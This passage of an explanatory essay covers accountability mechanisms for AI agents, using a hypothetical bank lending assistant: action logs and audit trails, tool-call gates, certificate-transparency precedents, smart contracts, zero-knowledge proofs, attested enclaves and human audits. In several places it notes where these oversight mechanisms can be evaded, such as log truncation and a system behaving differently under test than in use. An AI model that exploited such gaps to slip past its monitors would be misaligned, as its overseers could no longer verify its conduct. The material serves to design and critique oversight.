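| Coverage of the whole run | In what context | It omits blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
| Checkable policy | Whether the action complied | It has no field for human sign-off |
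| Attributable responsibility | Who or what was responsible | It names the agent that sent an email, but not the agent that requested it |
| Protected evidence | Whether the evidence can be trusted | Employees can edit it without leaving a sign |

Nian and colleagues also propose ways to measure the conditions. For recoverable actions there are two:

coverage = relevant actions with an entry / all relevant actions

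fidelity = the average share of the necessary fields that the entries preserve

Suppose an auditor needs the time, recipient, text and attachments of each letter. If the assistant sends 200 letters and the log records only the time and recipient of each, coverage is 100% but fidelity is 50%. The auditor can calculate fidelity from the log but needs an outside count to calculate coverage, because the log doesn't show how many actions are missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the phases of a run. If the log has no approval phase, perhaps nobody asked for approval or nobody recorded it.

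The scale for protected evidence has four levels: no protection, append-only storage, a hash chain and digital signatures. Signatures rank highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking works against an intruder who lacks the key, but the bank holds its own signing key, so even the top level is weaker than a log with independent witnesses.

### One missing field

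The condition on policy covers only rules that a program can check against the record, and it allows three results: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the record can't decide. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires and *R* the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the relevant entries. A program can decide the rule only if

*F* ⊆ *R*

If one required field is missing from every relevant entry, the log cannot show whether the rule was followed, no matter how many events the bank logged.

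Suppose the bank records the time and amount of each loan approval but not whether an employee signed off. On a day when approvals total 70,000 euros, an auditor can't tell whether the assistant exceeded its limit of 50,000. Nor can the auditor check any other rule that involves sign-off, such as a rule that an employee must approve any letter the judge has flagged. If the bank adds the field in April, the auditor still won't know which March approvals had sign-off. Digitally signing the old entries in April won't help much either, because it can't show that nobody changed them before then.

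This result follows almost directly from what "required" means, and Nian and colleagues don't present it as deep. It is also too strict for some days. If a day's approvals total only 30,000 euros, the assistant kept within its limit whether or not anyone signed off, so the auditor doesn't need the missing field. But the bank can't know in advance which days someone will dispute, so it should list the fields needed to check each rule before it puts the assistant into service.

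No field will settle whether a letter is degrading, so for that rule the log has to preserve the full text.

### How strong is the evidence?

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools that members of their group built. The first, a code scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

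These findings are security flaws, not missing log entries, so they are only indirect evidence about the logs. Nian and colleagues reasonably argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The count is also uncertain, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the same researchers scanned another project, the assistant OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, it classified 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad privileges.

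The second result comes from the gate that added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call. It worked with 14 agent frameworks, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The gate also kept the log, which is good evidence that one step can both check and record calls with little delay. But the records identified only the component that made each call, not the whole chain of agents and people behind it.

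The third concerns what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method gives each agent's word choices a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key, so an auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though the alternatives reached at most 4.2%. Developers have to build in the patterns beforehand. The method can't determine whether an action broke a rule, and nobody has yet tested it against someone trying to erase the patterns.

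Nian and colleagues have not fully audited any deployed system. Their results suggest that an auditor could meet each of the five conditions separately, but don't show how often an auditor could meet all five at once.

### Recording approvals and waivers

A log of the assistant's actions doesn't reveal who decided to put it into service. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a wider record that runs from the choice of a base model through training and testing to deployment and monitoring. It places three kinds of human decision in the same hash chain as the technical events:

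- an approval, such as permission to deploy a new version;
- a risk waiver, which permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose;
- an attestation, such as a statement that testing is complete.

Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reasons, the scope and any supporting documents.

In one of their scenarios, which is similar to the lending assistant, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage, and the underwriters later tell the customer that it was unsuitable for their income and risk profile. Investigators need to know which model and instructions were in use that day, which customers had access, and who had approved the release. At many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, emails and software tools. With an audit trail, the investigators could retrieve it by date. They would still have to interview staff to learn why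 the customer received that advice, because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, a sequence of events doesn't establish that one caused another.

The trail can also reveal neglect that never reaches a gate. Suppose the bank waives its bias test for 30 days to launch on time. If the assistant is still running on day 45 and the trail contains neither a test result nor a new waiver, a program can flag the breach.

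But an approval entry proves only that someone recorded an approval, not that the manager named in it read the test results. A plain hash chain also still looks consistent after someone removes its newest entries, so an auditor can't detect that truncation by recalculating the chain, although Ojewale and colleagues expect this check to work. Anchoring the trail to an outside timestamping service, which they suggest, would address this.

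Nian and colleagues consider this work complementary to theirs because it mainly tracks the model's history, while theirs tracks what an agent does during a run. The bank needs both, because a degrading letter might result from one unusual conversation or from a change to the instructions that a manager approved in a hurry.

### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The black box records time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions, ideally with its reasons. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's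 behaviour. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the researchers had by then built and tested several working models.

This design is better suited to testing truth than a log of letters. It can store the position the controller requested for a motor, the position the motor actually reached, camera images and sound. If a robot's stated reason for moving was that the path was clear, but the camera image shows a person in the way, investigators know the reason was wrong.

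The draft is weaker on completeness and integrity. In the operational records, the sensor readings, motor positions, decisions and reasons are all optional, so a robot could meet the standard while recording little more than the time. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. That may be acceptable for investigating an accident, where the last few minutes matter most, but it would be a poor choice for a bank, where a customer might complain a year later. Each record carries a checksum, a short value that reveals accidental damage. It isn't cryptographic, so it offers little protection against someone who edits a record and recalculates the checksum.

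### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested precedent for a public, tamper-evident log is Certificate Transparency, which is used in website security. A website proves to browsers that it controls its domain name by presenting a certificate signed by a company or agency called a *certificate authority*. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party may be able to impersonate the site. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this led to the introduction of Certificate Transparency.

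Under this system, several independent organisations run public logs of certificates. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that at least two logs have received it. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The system makes a wrongly issued certificate available for others to find, but it does not directly prevent an authority from issuing one.

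Certificate Transparency avoids some of the difficulties at the bank. The logs hold the certificates themselves, so there is no separate description that could be false. Browsers also reject unlogged certificates, which gives authorities a strong reason to log everything. The log can't show whether an authority was entitled to issue a certificate, but the domain owner can usually tell.

### Symantec and the browser makers

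On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a pre-certificate, a preliminary version for the logs, for google.com. Google hadn't requested it. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) wrote in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google discovered it through the logs. The pre-certificate was for an "extended validation" certificate, which displays a site owner's verified identity. Chrome had required logging since that January, but only for certificates of this kind.

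Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little basis for disputing Symantec's figure. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its certificates from 1 June 2016.

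In January 2017, a post on a public forum drew attention to additional questionable certificates, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. This time Google's main complaint was that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and nobody could have learned that from a certificate. The wrongly issued certificates gave people reason to question Symantec, but they had to look into how the company operated to find the cause.

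Browser makers penalized Symantec severely. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes their consensus to withdraw trust from Symantec's old certificate system in stages. Chrome 65 rejected certificates issued from it after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 rejected those issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Google had demanded full logging. Chrome 70 was to reject the rest. Website operators had to replace their certificates or their sites would stop working in Chrome. Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities in the world, so an immediate ban would have disrupted many sites whose operators had done nothing wrong. The first stages took effect in 2018, more than two years after Google found the certificate for its own domain.

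### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

In a more recent case, the evidence sat in public logs for a year and a half. Millions of devices look up websites through a service that the internet company Cloudflare runs at the address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake while testing its systems.

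The earliest public report in Cloudflare's timeline is a forum post of 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then misjudged two reports sent to its programme for reporting security flaws. It started to investigate on 3 September, after someone raised the matter on a public mailing list. Three of the certificates were still valid that day (Zhang, 2025, *Incident Report*).

Cloudflare was better placed than most organisations to notice, because it runs certificate logs and offers its customers alerts about new certificates for their domains. But its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also had so many legitimate certificates that its staff couldn't review every alert by hand, so it had not switched on alerts for all its domains. Too many false alarms can therefore make a log useless in practice, much as too many false blocks can make a gate useless.

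Cloudflare considered itself lucky that the certificates were in the logs. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most other programs that connect to services like 1.1.1.1 don't. Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and any such program that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

The response was quick once people had read the entries. About nine hours after being notified, Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

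### Who would read the bank's log?

An applicant is the nearest equivalent to a domain owner. She knows her own salary, so she can recognise a false reason about her income that would look plausible to a stranger. But the bank has to keep loan files confidential, so she can check only her own entry and can't see that applicants of a different ethnicity received loans on the same figures. Someone with access to many files has to look for that, with enough time and good enough filters to avoid Cloudflare's problem.

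The bank could copy the browsers' rule by having its mail server reject any letter without a receipt from the log. This would help prevent accidental omissions, but the bank controls the mail server and could switch the rule off. Certificate authorities don't control the browsers that check their certificates.

The largest difference is in what happens after someone finds a violation. Browser makers could make Symantec's certificates worthless by changing their own software. A consumer association that holds the bank's signed summaries can prove that the bank deleted a refusal, but it has to take that evidence to someone with the power to fine the bank or make it reconsider the loan.

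## Can smart contracts and cryptographic proofs replace trust in the operator?

One proposal is to give that power to a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when its conditions are met. The contract could withdraw the assistant's permission to operate, or take a fine from money the bank had deposited, without waiting for an official. In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, Carlson (2019) proposed storing ethical rules for AI on a distributed ledger so that nobody could alter them. He thought smart contracts were necessary because advanced AI might evolve too fast for people to monitor.

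### The ETHOS proposal

Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, developed the idea into a framework called ETHOS. Its main parts are:

- A public registry gives each AI agent an identity and one of four risk levels. An agent that manages money would count as high risk.
- Certificates that nobody can transfer show which audits the agent has passed, for example on bias or privacy. A smart contract flags or revokes them after a breach.
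- *Oracles*, services that report outside facts to a smart contract, supply performance logs and user feedback.
- Validators check the oracles' reports. Each validator puts up a deposit and loses it for approving false data.
- A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, a group that governs itself through votes recorded on a blockchain, sets the rules. Regulators, developers, auditors and users can all vote, and experts' votes may count for more in their own field.

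The argument for ETHOS starts from the bank's conflict of interest in policing its own assistant. Giving enforcement to a single authority creates other risks, because companies may capture it or operate from outside its jurisdiction. Under ETHOS, a large bank and a small one would face the same published rule, and neither could persuade an official to delay the penalty. Anyone could look up an agent's certificates before dealing with it.

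Chaffer and colleagues present ETHOS as a conceptual framework and say it lacks empirical validation. Kulothungan (2025), in *A Blockchain-Enabled Approach to Cross-Border Compliance and Trust*, proposes a similar approach for finance, in which accredited auditors would regularly examine credit-scoring models and record their findings on a blockchain that regulators in several countries could read.

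### From a degrading letter to a fine

Suppose the bank has registered its lending assistant under ETHOS and deposited money to cover fines, and the assistant sends a letter that mocks an applicant's income. The bank's deposit is an added assumption, because ETHOS provides for fines but describes deposits only from validators.

| Step | What happens | Who has to be believed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The applicant uploads the letter | The applicant, unless the letter matches an entry in the bank's log |
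| Report | An oracle passes her complaint to the blockchain | The oracle's operator, who could drop or alter complaints |
| Verification | Validators vote on whether the letter is degrading | A majority of the validators |
| Decision | The contract compares the verdict with the rule | The programmers who wrote the contract and the voters who chose the rule |
| Fine | The contract transfers 5,000 euros from the deposit | Nobody |
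| Revocation | The contract cancels the assistant's certificate | Whoever is supposed to stop an uncertified assistant |
| Appeal | Jurors review the case | The jurors |

Only the fine can be enforced without further trust, because the contract already controls the money. Revoking the assistant's certificate doesn't stop it from sending letters, because it runs on the bank's own computers. Revocation works only if something outside the bank's control, such as a payment network, refuses to deal with uncertified agents.

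A smart contract could enforce the bank's daily limit much better if the bank paid out loans in digital tokens on the same blockchain. The contract could hold the tokens and refuse to release more than 50,000 euros' worth a day without a second signature. The assistant could not then bypass the limit, and the bank could not quietly change it, provided the contract gave the bank no power to do so. However, the contract would still accept a signature made with a stolen key.

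### The oracle problem

Most of the bank's rules concern events outside the blockchain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can ensure only that data came from a particular source. If it fetches a weather report from a chosen website, it can't ensure that the report is right, although a reliable source is often good evidence. For the bank, an oracle could show that a complaint came from a consumer association's website, but not that the letter was degrading.

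ETHOS addresses this by using several oracles and having validators compare their data with other sources. That works for facts such as a loan amount, which also appears in the payment system, but no second source records whether a letter is degrading. If the contract treats the majority's verdict as correct and penalises dissenters, validators have an incentive to predict how the others will vote. A validator who finds the letter degrading but expects the rest to let it pass risks money by voting honestly.

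The contract can't make the judgement itself either. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, many computers repeat every step of a contract, so computation is scarce. Ethereum measures computing work in units of "gas", and a multiplication uses 5 units. Suppose each block has room for 60 million units and the network adds a block every 12 seconds. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to produce one token of text. The multiplications alone would fill about 583 blocks, or nearly two hours of the network's entire capacity. The model that makes the judgement therefore has to run outside the blockchain, and an oracle has to report the result to the contract.

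Smart contracts can check simple limits with little added delay. In *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*, Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025) had AI agents propose changes to simulated stock levels, traffic lights and health monitors. Smart contracts on a private blockchain checked whether the agent was on an approved list and whether the action stayed within safety limits. These checks blocked 14 unsafe actions and raised the average decision time from 1.42 to 1.82 seconds.

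The comparison system had no checks, so an ordinary gate with the same limits might have blocked the same 14 actions. It could also have been faster, since the gate that Nian and colleagues built typically added less than a hundredth of a second. A blockchain can prevent any single organisation from controlling the limits, but that benefit depends on who runs its computers.

### Votes, overrides and liability

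Someone also has to decide what the contract enforces. Kulothungan notes that voting power in systems like his is typically proportional to the number of tokens a participant holds. A few large banks could then buy enough tokens to adopt a lenient definition of "degrading". He suggests limits on any one participant's votes, or *quadratic voting*, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens:

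votes = √tokens

A bank with 10,000 tokens would have 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if it split the tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account would have 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. Both remedies therefore depend on a reliable way to tell which accounts belong to the same owner. ETHOS gives extra weight to experts and participants with good reputations, which helps only if voters trust whoever decides who counts as an expert.

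People may also refuse to accept what a contract does. The DAO, an investment fund launched on Ethereum in 2016, raised about $150 million, and its participants were to vote on how to invest it. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words. The contract paid out money before updating its record of the payment. That June, an attacker requested the same payment repeatedly before the update and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million, into a separate fund.

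The contract had run exactly as written, but in July most of Ethereum's participants adopted new software that moved the ether to another contract, from which investors could recover it. A minority objected that this broke the promise of rules nobody could override, and kept the unaltered blockchain running as Ethereum Classic.

The majority had a good reason, since few investors had meant to agree to a programming error. But the episode showed that the code's authority depended on people still accepting its results. Thousands of participants are also unlikely to change a public blockchain for a small bank that loses its deposit to a faulty contract.

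If a false report leads the contract to fine the bank, it is unclear who should compensate the bank, because the oracle's operator, the validators, the programmers and the voters all contributed. Chaffer and colleagues hold developers and operators responsible first and would require insurance for high-risk agents, but they leave cases of shared fault to legal mechanisms that they don't specify. They also raise the possibility of giving highly autonomous agents a limited legal status, which could make the agents themselves liable for damage. They acknowledge that this has worrying implications, one of which is that a company could assign liability to an agent with no money.

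### Agent registries in 2026

Allen and colleagues found no real adoption of decentralised governance in mainstream AI. But public registries of agents do exist. ERC-8004, a standard that reached Ethereum's main network in January 2026, provides for three registries. One gives agents identities, one collects ratings from clients, and one is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the identities and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents, but most entries were placeholders. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one declared service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study that also found many registrations and little activity.

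The ratings were poor evidence of quality. At least 98.7% of those on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so nothing showed that the reviewer had used the agent. Owners can't rate their own agents directly, but they can do it from another account. Xiong and colleagues traced who had first funded each reviewer's account, and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated. A shared source of funds doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents.

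Manipulating an average is cheap. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and no rating can exceed *v*, the number of top ratings needed to raise the average to a target *t* is:

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*), rounded up

An assistant with nine ratings averaging 80 out of 100 would need nine more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. These would cost about two and a half cents in total at the median price on Base, $0.0027 per rating. ERC-8004 also doesn't enforce a maximum or minimum rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

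The designers of ERC-8004 expected other services to select credible reviewers and calculate better scores, and did not intend the plain average to serve as a trust score. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems needed to judge reviewers did not yet exist. The registry for independent checks, the closest equivalent to ETHOS's validators, was not yet in use on any of the three blockchains.

An operator may also be able to shed an agent's record of bad conduct. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes an agent's identity in the registry from its lasting economic identity, and notes that ERC-8004 provides only the first. If the bank's assistant collected bad ratings, the bank could register it again under a new number. The bank could also buy an identity with good ratings, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable, unlike ETHOS's certificates. Xiong and colleagues measured registrations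 and ratings, not conduct, and there appears to be no published evidence that ERC-8004 has made agents behave better.

### Proving which model made a decision

A contract would need to trust oracles less if their reports came with evidence that anyone could check. A *zero-knowledge proof* provides such evidence for computations. It shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the secret data that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the technique to private AI models. At the bank, it would work like this:

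1. The bank publishes a hash of its credit model's parameters, which commits it to that model.
2. The model receives an application and refuses it.
3. The bank's software expresses the model's calculation as a long list of equations. It then produces a proof that parameters with the published hash satisfy all of them for this application and this refusal.
4. The applicant, an auditor or a smart contract checks the proof against the hash, the application and the decision.

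The equations describe each small step. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, show how to express division, which these systems can't perform directly. To prove that *a* divided by *c* gives *b* when rounded down, the software proves that there is a remainder *r* for which

*a* = *b* × *c* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < *c*

For 17 divided by 5, the equation is 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. The cryptography lets someone confirm that every equation holds without seeing the hidden numbers.

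Such proofs would stop the bank from passing an audit with one model and then using another. They would also let an auditor test a stated reason for a decision, such as low income, by checking what the same model decides when the income is higher, without the bank handing over the model.

The same method can prove a test score. The bank produces a proof for each test case, then either publishes them all or adds another proof that the combined score is correct. The second option keeps individual results private, but it can hide differences between groups. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system that is much more accurate for white and male faces. An outsider could discover this from the individual results but not from the combined score.

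Proving takes far more computation than running the model. South and colleagues therefore suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the bank sends its decision immediately and the proof later. Alternatively, auditors could demand proofs only for decisions they pick at random. If the bank used an unapproved model for a share *s* of its decisions, *k* random challenges would expose at least one with a probability of:

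1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With *s* = 5% and 60 challenges, the probability is about 95%. The bank must have logged the applications and decisions beforehand, or it could change them when the auditor asks.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended proofs to training with ZKAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and proves that training on it produced the committed model. An outsider can then request a calculation on the hidden data and model, such as a search for copyrighted images, and receive the answer with a proof. An audit cost as little as $10 for a small, simple recommendation system and $108 for a small image classifier. For the classifier, proving a training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

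*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prove that a confidential neural network meets a fairness criterion. A later system, *FairZK* (2025), produced such a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Many credit models are smaller, so the bank could probably produce one each time it retrained its model.

### What proofs cost for large models

The language model that writes the letters is a harder case. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier proof system, needed 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. Even if one run could cover a whole letter, proving the bank's 200 daily letters would take the system almost 22 hours.

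The same paper proposes a much faster method that commits to all the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. However, each check covers only part of the calculation, and the proof discloses some of the model's parameters.

Other researchers are trying to make full proofs practical. *NanoZK* (2026) generates a separate proof for each layer of a model, so that many computers can share the work. It reports proofs of about 6.9 kilobytes per layer for layers up to 768 values wide, compared with 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its proofs have the same size and take the same time to check however large the model is, but most of the computation goes into producing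 them.

Proofs of training are further from everyday use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but it calculates them by adding up benchmarks of individual operations on artificial data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, while systems that make decisions constantly should use random sampling or trusted hardware. Under that approach, the bank would prove a disputed decision and spot-check the rest.

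### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, an area of memory that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed hash, called an *attestation*, lets someone elsewhere check which program is running.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used enclaves to test models that neither the auditor nor the public may see. The auditor sends encrypted test questions to the enclave, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and issues an attestation that links hashes of the model, the questions and the test software to the score. Later, users can send requests to an enclave that runs only the tested model, and each answer comes with its own attestation.

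Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts for each of three tests. They compared it with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and an uncompressed version on a graphics processor:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

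The shielding itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor, because the prototype's enclaves did not support graphics processors. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect this ratio to fall to about five with graphics processors that support enclaves.

Even the slow enclave prototype was faster than a full proof. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model of similar size, and the enclave could have generated about 700 tokens in that time. The comparison is rough because the hardware and models differed.

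In exchange, users must trust the manufacturer, in this case Amazon. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key or finds a flaw in the shielding may be able to forge attestations or read the secret model. Researchers have demonstrated several attacks on enclaves. Running the same audit on chips from different manufacturers makes a false result less likely, but any one faulty chip could then leak the model and the test questions.

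Compression adds another difficulty because the developer may test a compressed model and then deploy the full one. An attestation can show that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The scores in the table suggest that they may behave differently, although the two versions also ran with different settings.

### Choosing the test

Neither technique can show that a test was worth running. Suppose the bank proves that its credit model met a limit on wrongful refusals for 500 past applicants. The proof would be valid even if all 500 had steady salaries, but the result would then be weak evidence of how the model treats the students and freelancers who apply now. Similarly, a model could pass an attested test for toxic language and still write polite letters that patronise applicants.

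The bank could also run many tests and publish only the best result. If an unfair model has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests.

The data behind a proof may also be wrong. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against manipulated training data. If someone had recorded repaid loans from one district as defaults, the bank could still prove that it had trained its model correctly on those records. *FairZK* calculates fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, so someone has to vouch for the summary.

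A regulator could prevent some of this by choosing the test cases after the bank has published the hash of its model, and by having every run logged, including failures. Keeping the cases secret would stop the bank from training its model on them, but applicants and researchers could not then judge whether the cases were representative. They would have to trust the regulator's selection, as well as its choice among conflicting measures of fairness.

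## Who examines the records, and what follows a breach?

A regulator who picks the bank's test cases is doing part of an auditor's job. An auditor may hold the bank to a law as well as to its own stated ethics, and gates and logs supply some of the evidence. That evidence has no effect unless someone reads it and someone with power over the bank is willing to act on it.

### Auditors on the payroll

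Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an audit that a company's own employees would carry out before a product is released. All but one of them worked at Google. Their audit measures the product against the company's published AI principles and has five stages:

1. *Scoping*: the auditors confirm which principles apply and assess whom the product could affect.
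2. *Mapping*: they find out who is responsible for each part, interview those people and start a list of possible failures.
3. *Artifact collection*: they gather the documents on the data and the model, and may require the engineers to write any that are missing.
4. *Testing*: they try to provoke failures, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection*: they compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers, or the company abandons the product.

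Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit procedure with two fictional clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that the booth may not work for people who smile differently, including some autistic people, and that 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The company can add more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off by default. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the company might stall or cancel the project. Because the clients are fictional, the examples can't show how often a real company would accept an auditor's advice to cancel.

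At the bank, the same procedure would have shown before launch that nobody had decided which measure of fairness the credit model should meet. It would also have produced a *design history file*, a collection of all the audit's documents that lets a later reader reconstruct the main decisions.

The case for using employees as auditors is that they can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, while outsiders can often only send a system inputs and look at the outputs. But employees share an interest with the people they audit. Raji and colleagues admit that this makes objectivity hard to maintain, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They add that in industries where internal audits work well, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, the audits are only one part of a larger system of required checks.

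Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, use the broader term *ethics-based auditing* for a structured process of assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms, beyond what the law requires. The auditor may be a government body, a contractor or a department of the company, provided it is independent of day-to-day management. They distinguish three approaches. At the bank, a functionality audit would examine why the credit model refuses people, a code audit would review the software, and an impact audit would examine who ended up without a loan.

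Their auditor identifies the values already embedded in the system, without deciding what fairness means, so that the bank has to defend its choice in public. They want audits to continue for as long as the system is in use, because AI systems change after release. A good log would save an auditor a great deal of work in these continuing audits.

Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on auditing. Nobody has settled who should audit whom. Auditors may lack the access they need, companies may try to deceive them, and a system may behave differently in a test than in use. Even when an audit finds a flaw, the company may be powerful enough to leave it unfixed. They argue that governments should authorise independent agencies to carry out the audits but keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions themselves. The proposal comes from a short commentary and has no trial to support it, but later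 evidence mostly does.

### Which audits had consequences?

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) asked in *AI auditing* what happened after people audited AI systems. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. Only some of these audits led to any form of accountability.

Academic audits tended to end with a publication. Researchers measured bias carefully but rarely demanded action on their findings, and the effect of their audits was usually unclear. But one audit of a popular image dataset led to the dataset's withdrawal, and *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial face analysis made more errors on darker-skinned women, led companies to improve their products.

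Journalists had the most visible effects. Their investigations helped end the use of an algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants, and helped bring about a settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its advertising tools for housing. Civil society groups often went to court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, obtained an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The UK's data protection regulator could impose penalties itself, and fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

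The consultancies' record was harder to assess, partly because clients keep the results private. In the best-documented case, the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. HireVue later announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics said that HireVue had misrepresented the audit's findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls the general danger *audit-washing*, in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to appear accountable.

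The comparison between professions is weaker than it looks because Birhane and colleagues searched academic conferences systematically, but for journalism they looked at two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. A sample of famous investigations will include many that led to change. The individual cases are still informative because each shows what came between the finding and the result, usually a court, a regulator or bad publicity.

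Birhane and colleagues also use an unusually broad definition of *internal* auditors, which covers anyone who has a contract with the organisation they audit, even if they work for another firm. By that definition, an accountant whom the bank hires to check its lending assistant is an internal auditor, and so are most of the auditors that AI laws require. Internal auditors get better access, but the client may narrow their task or keep their findings secret. External auditors can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they struggle to get information and the company can ignore them. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor matters less than the audit's goal, target and scope, and how the auditor communicates the findings.

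### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the audit on its website and tell applicants about the software.

The audit's central figure is the *impact ratio*:

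impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

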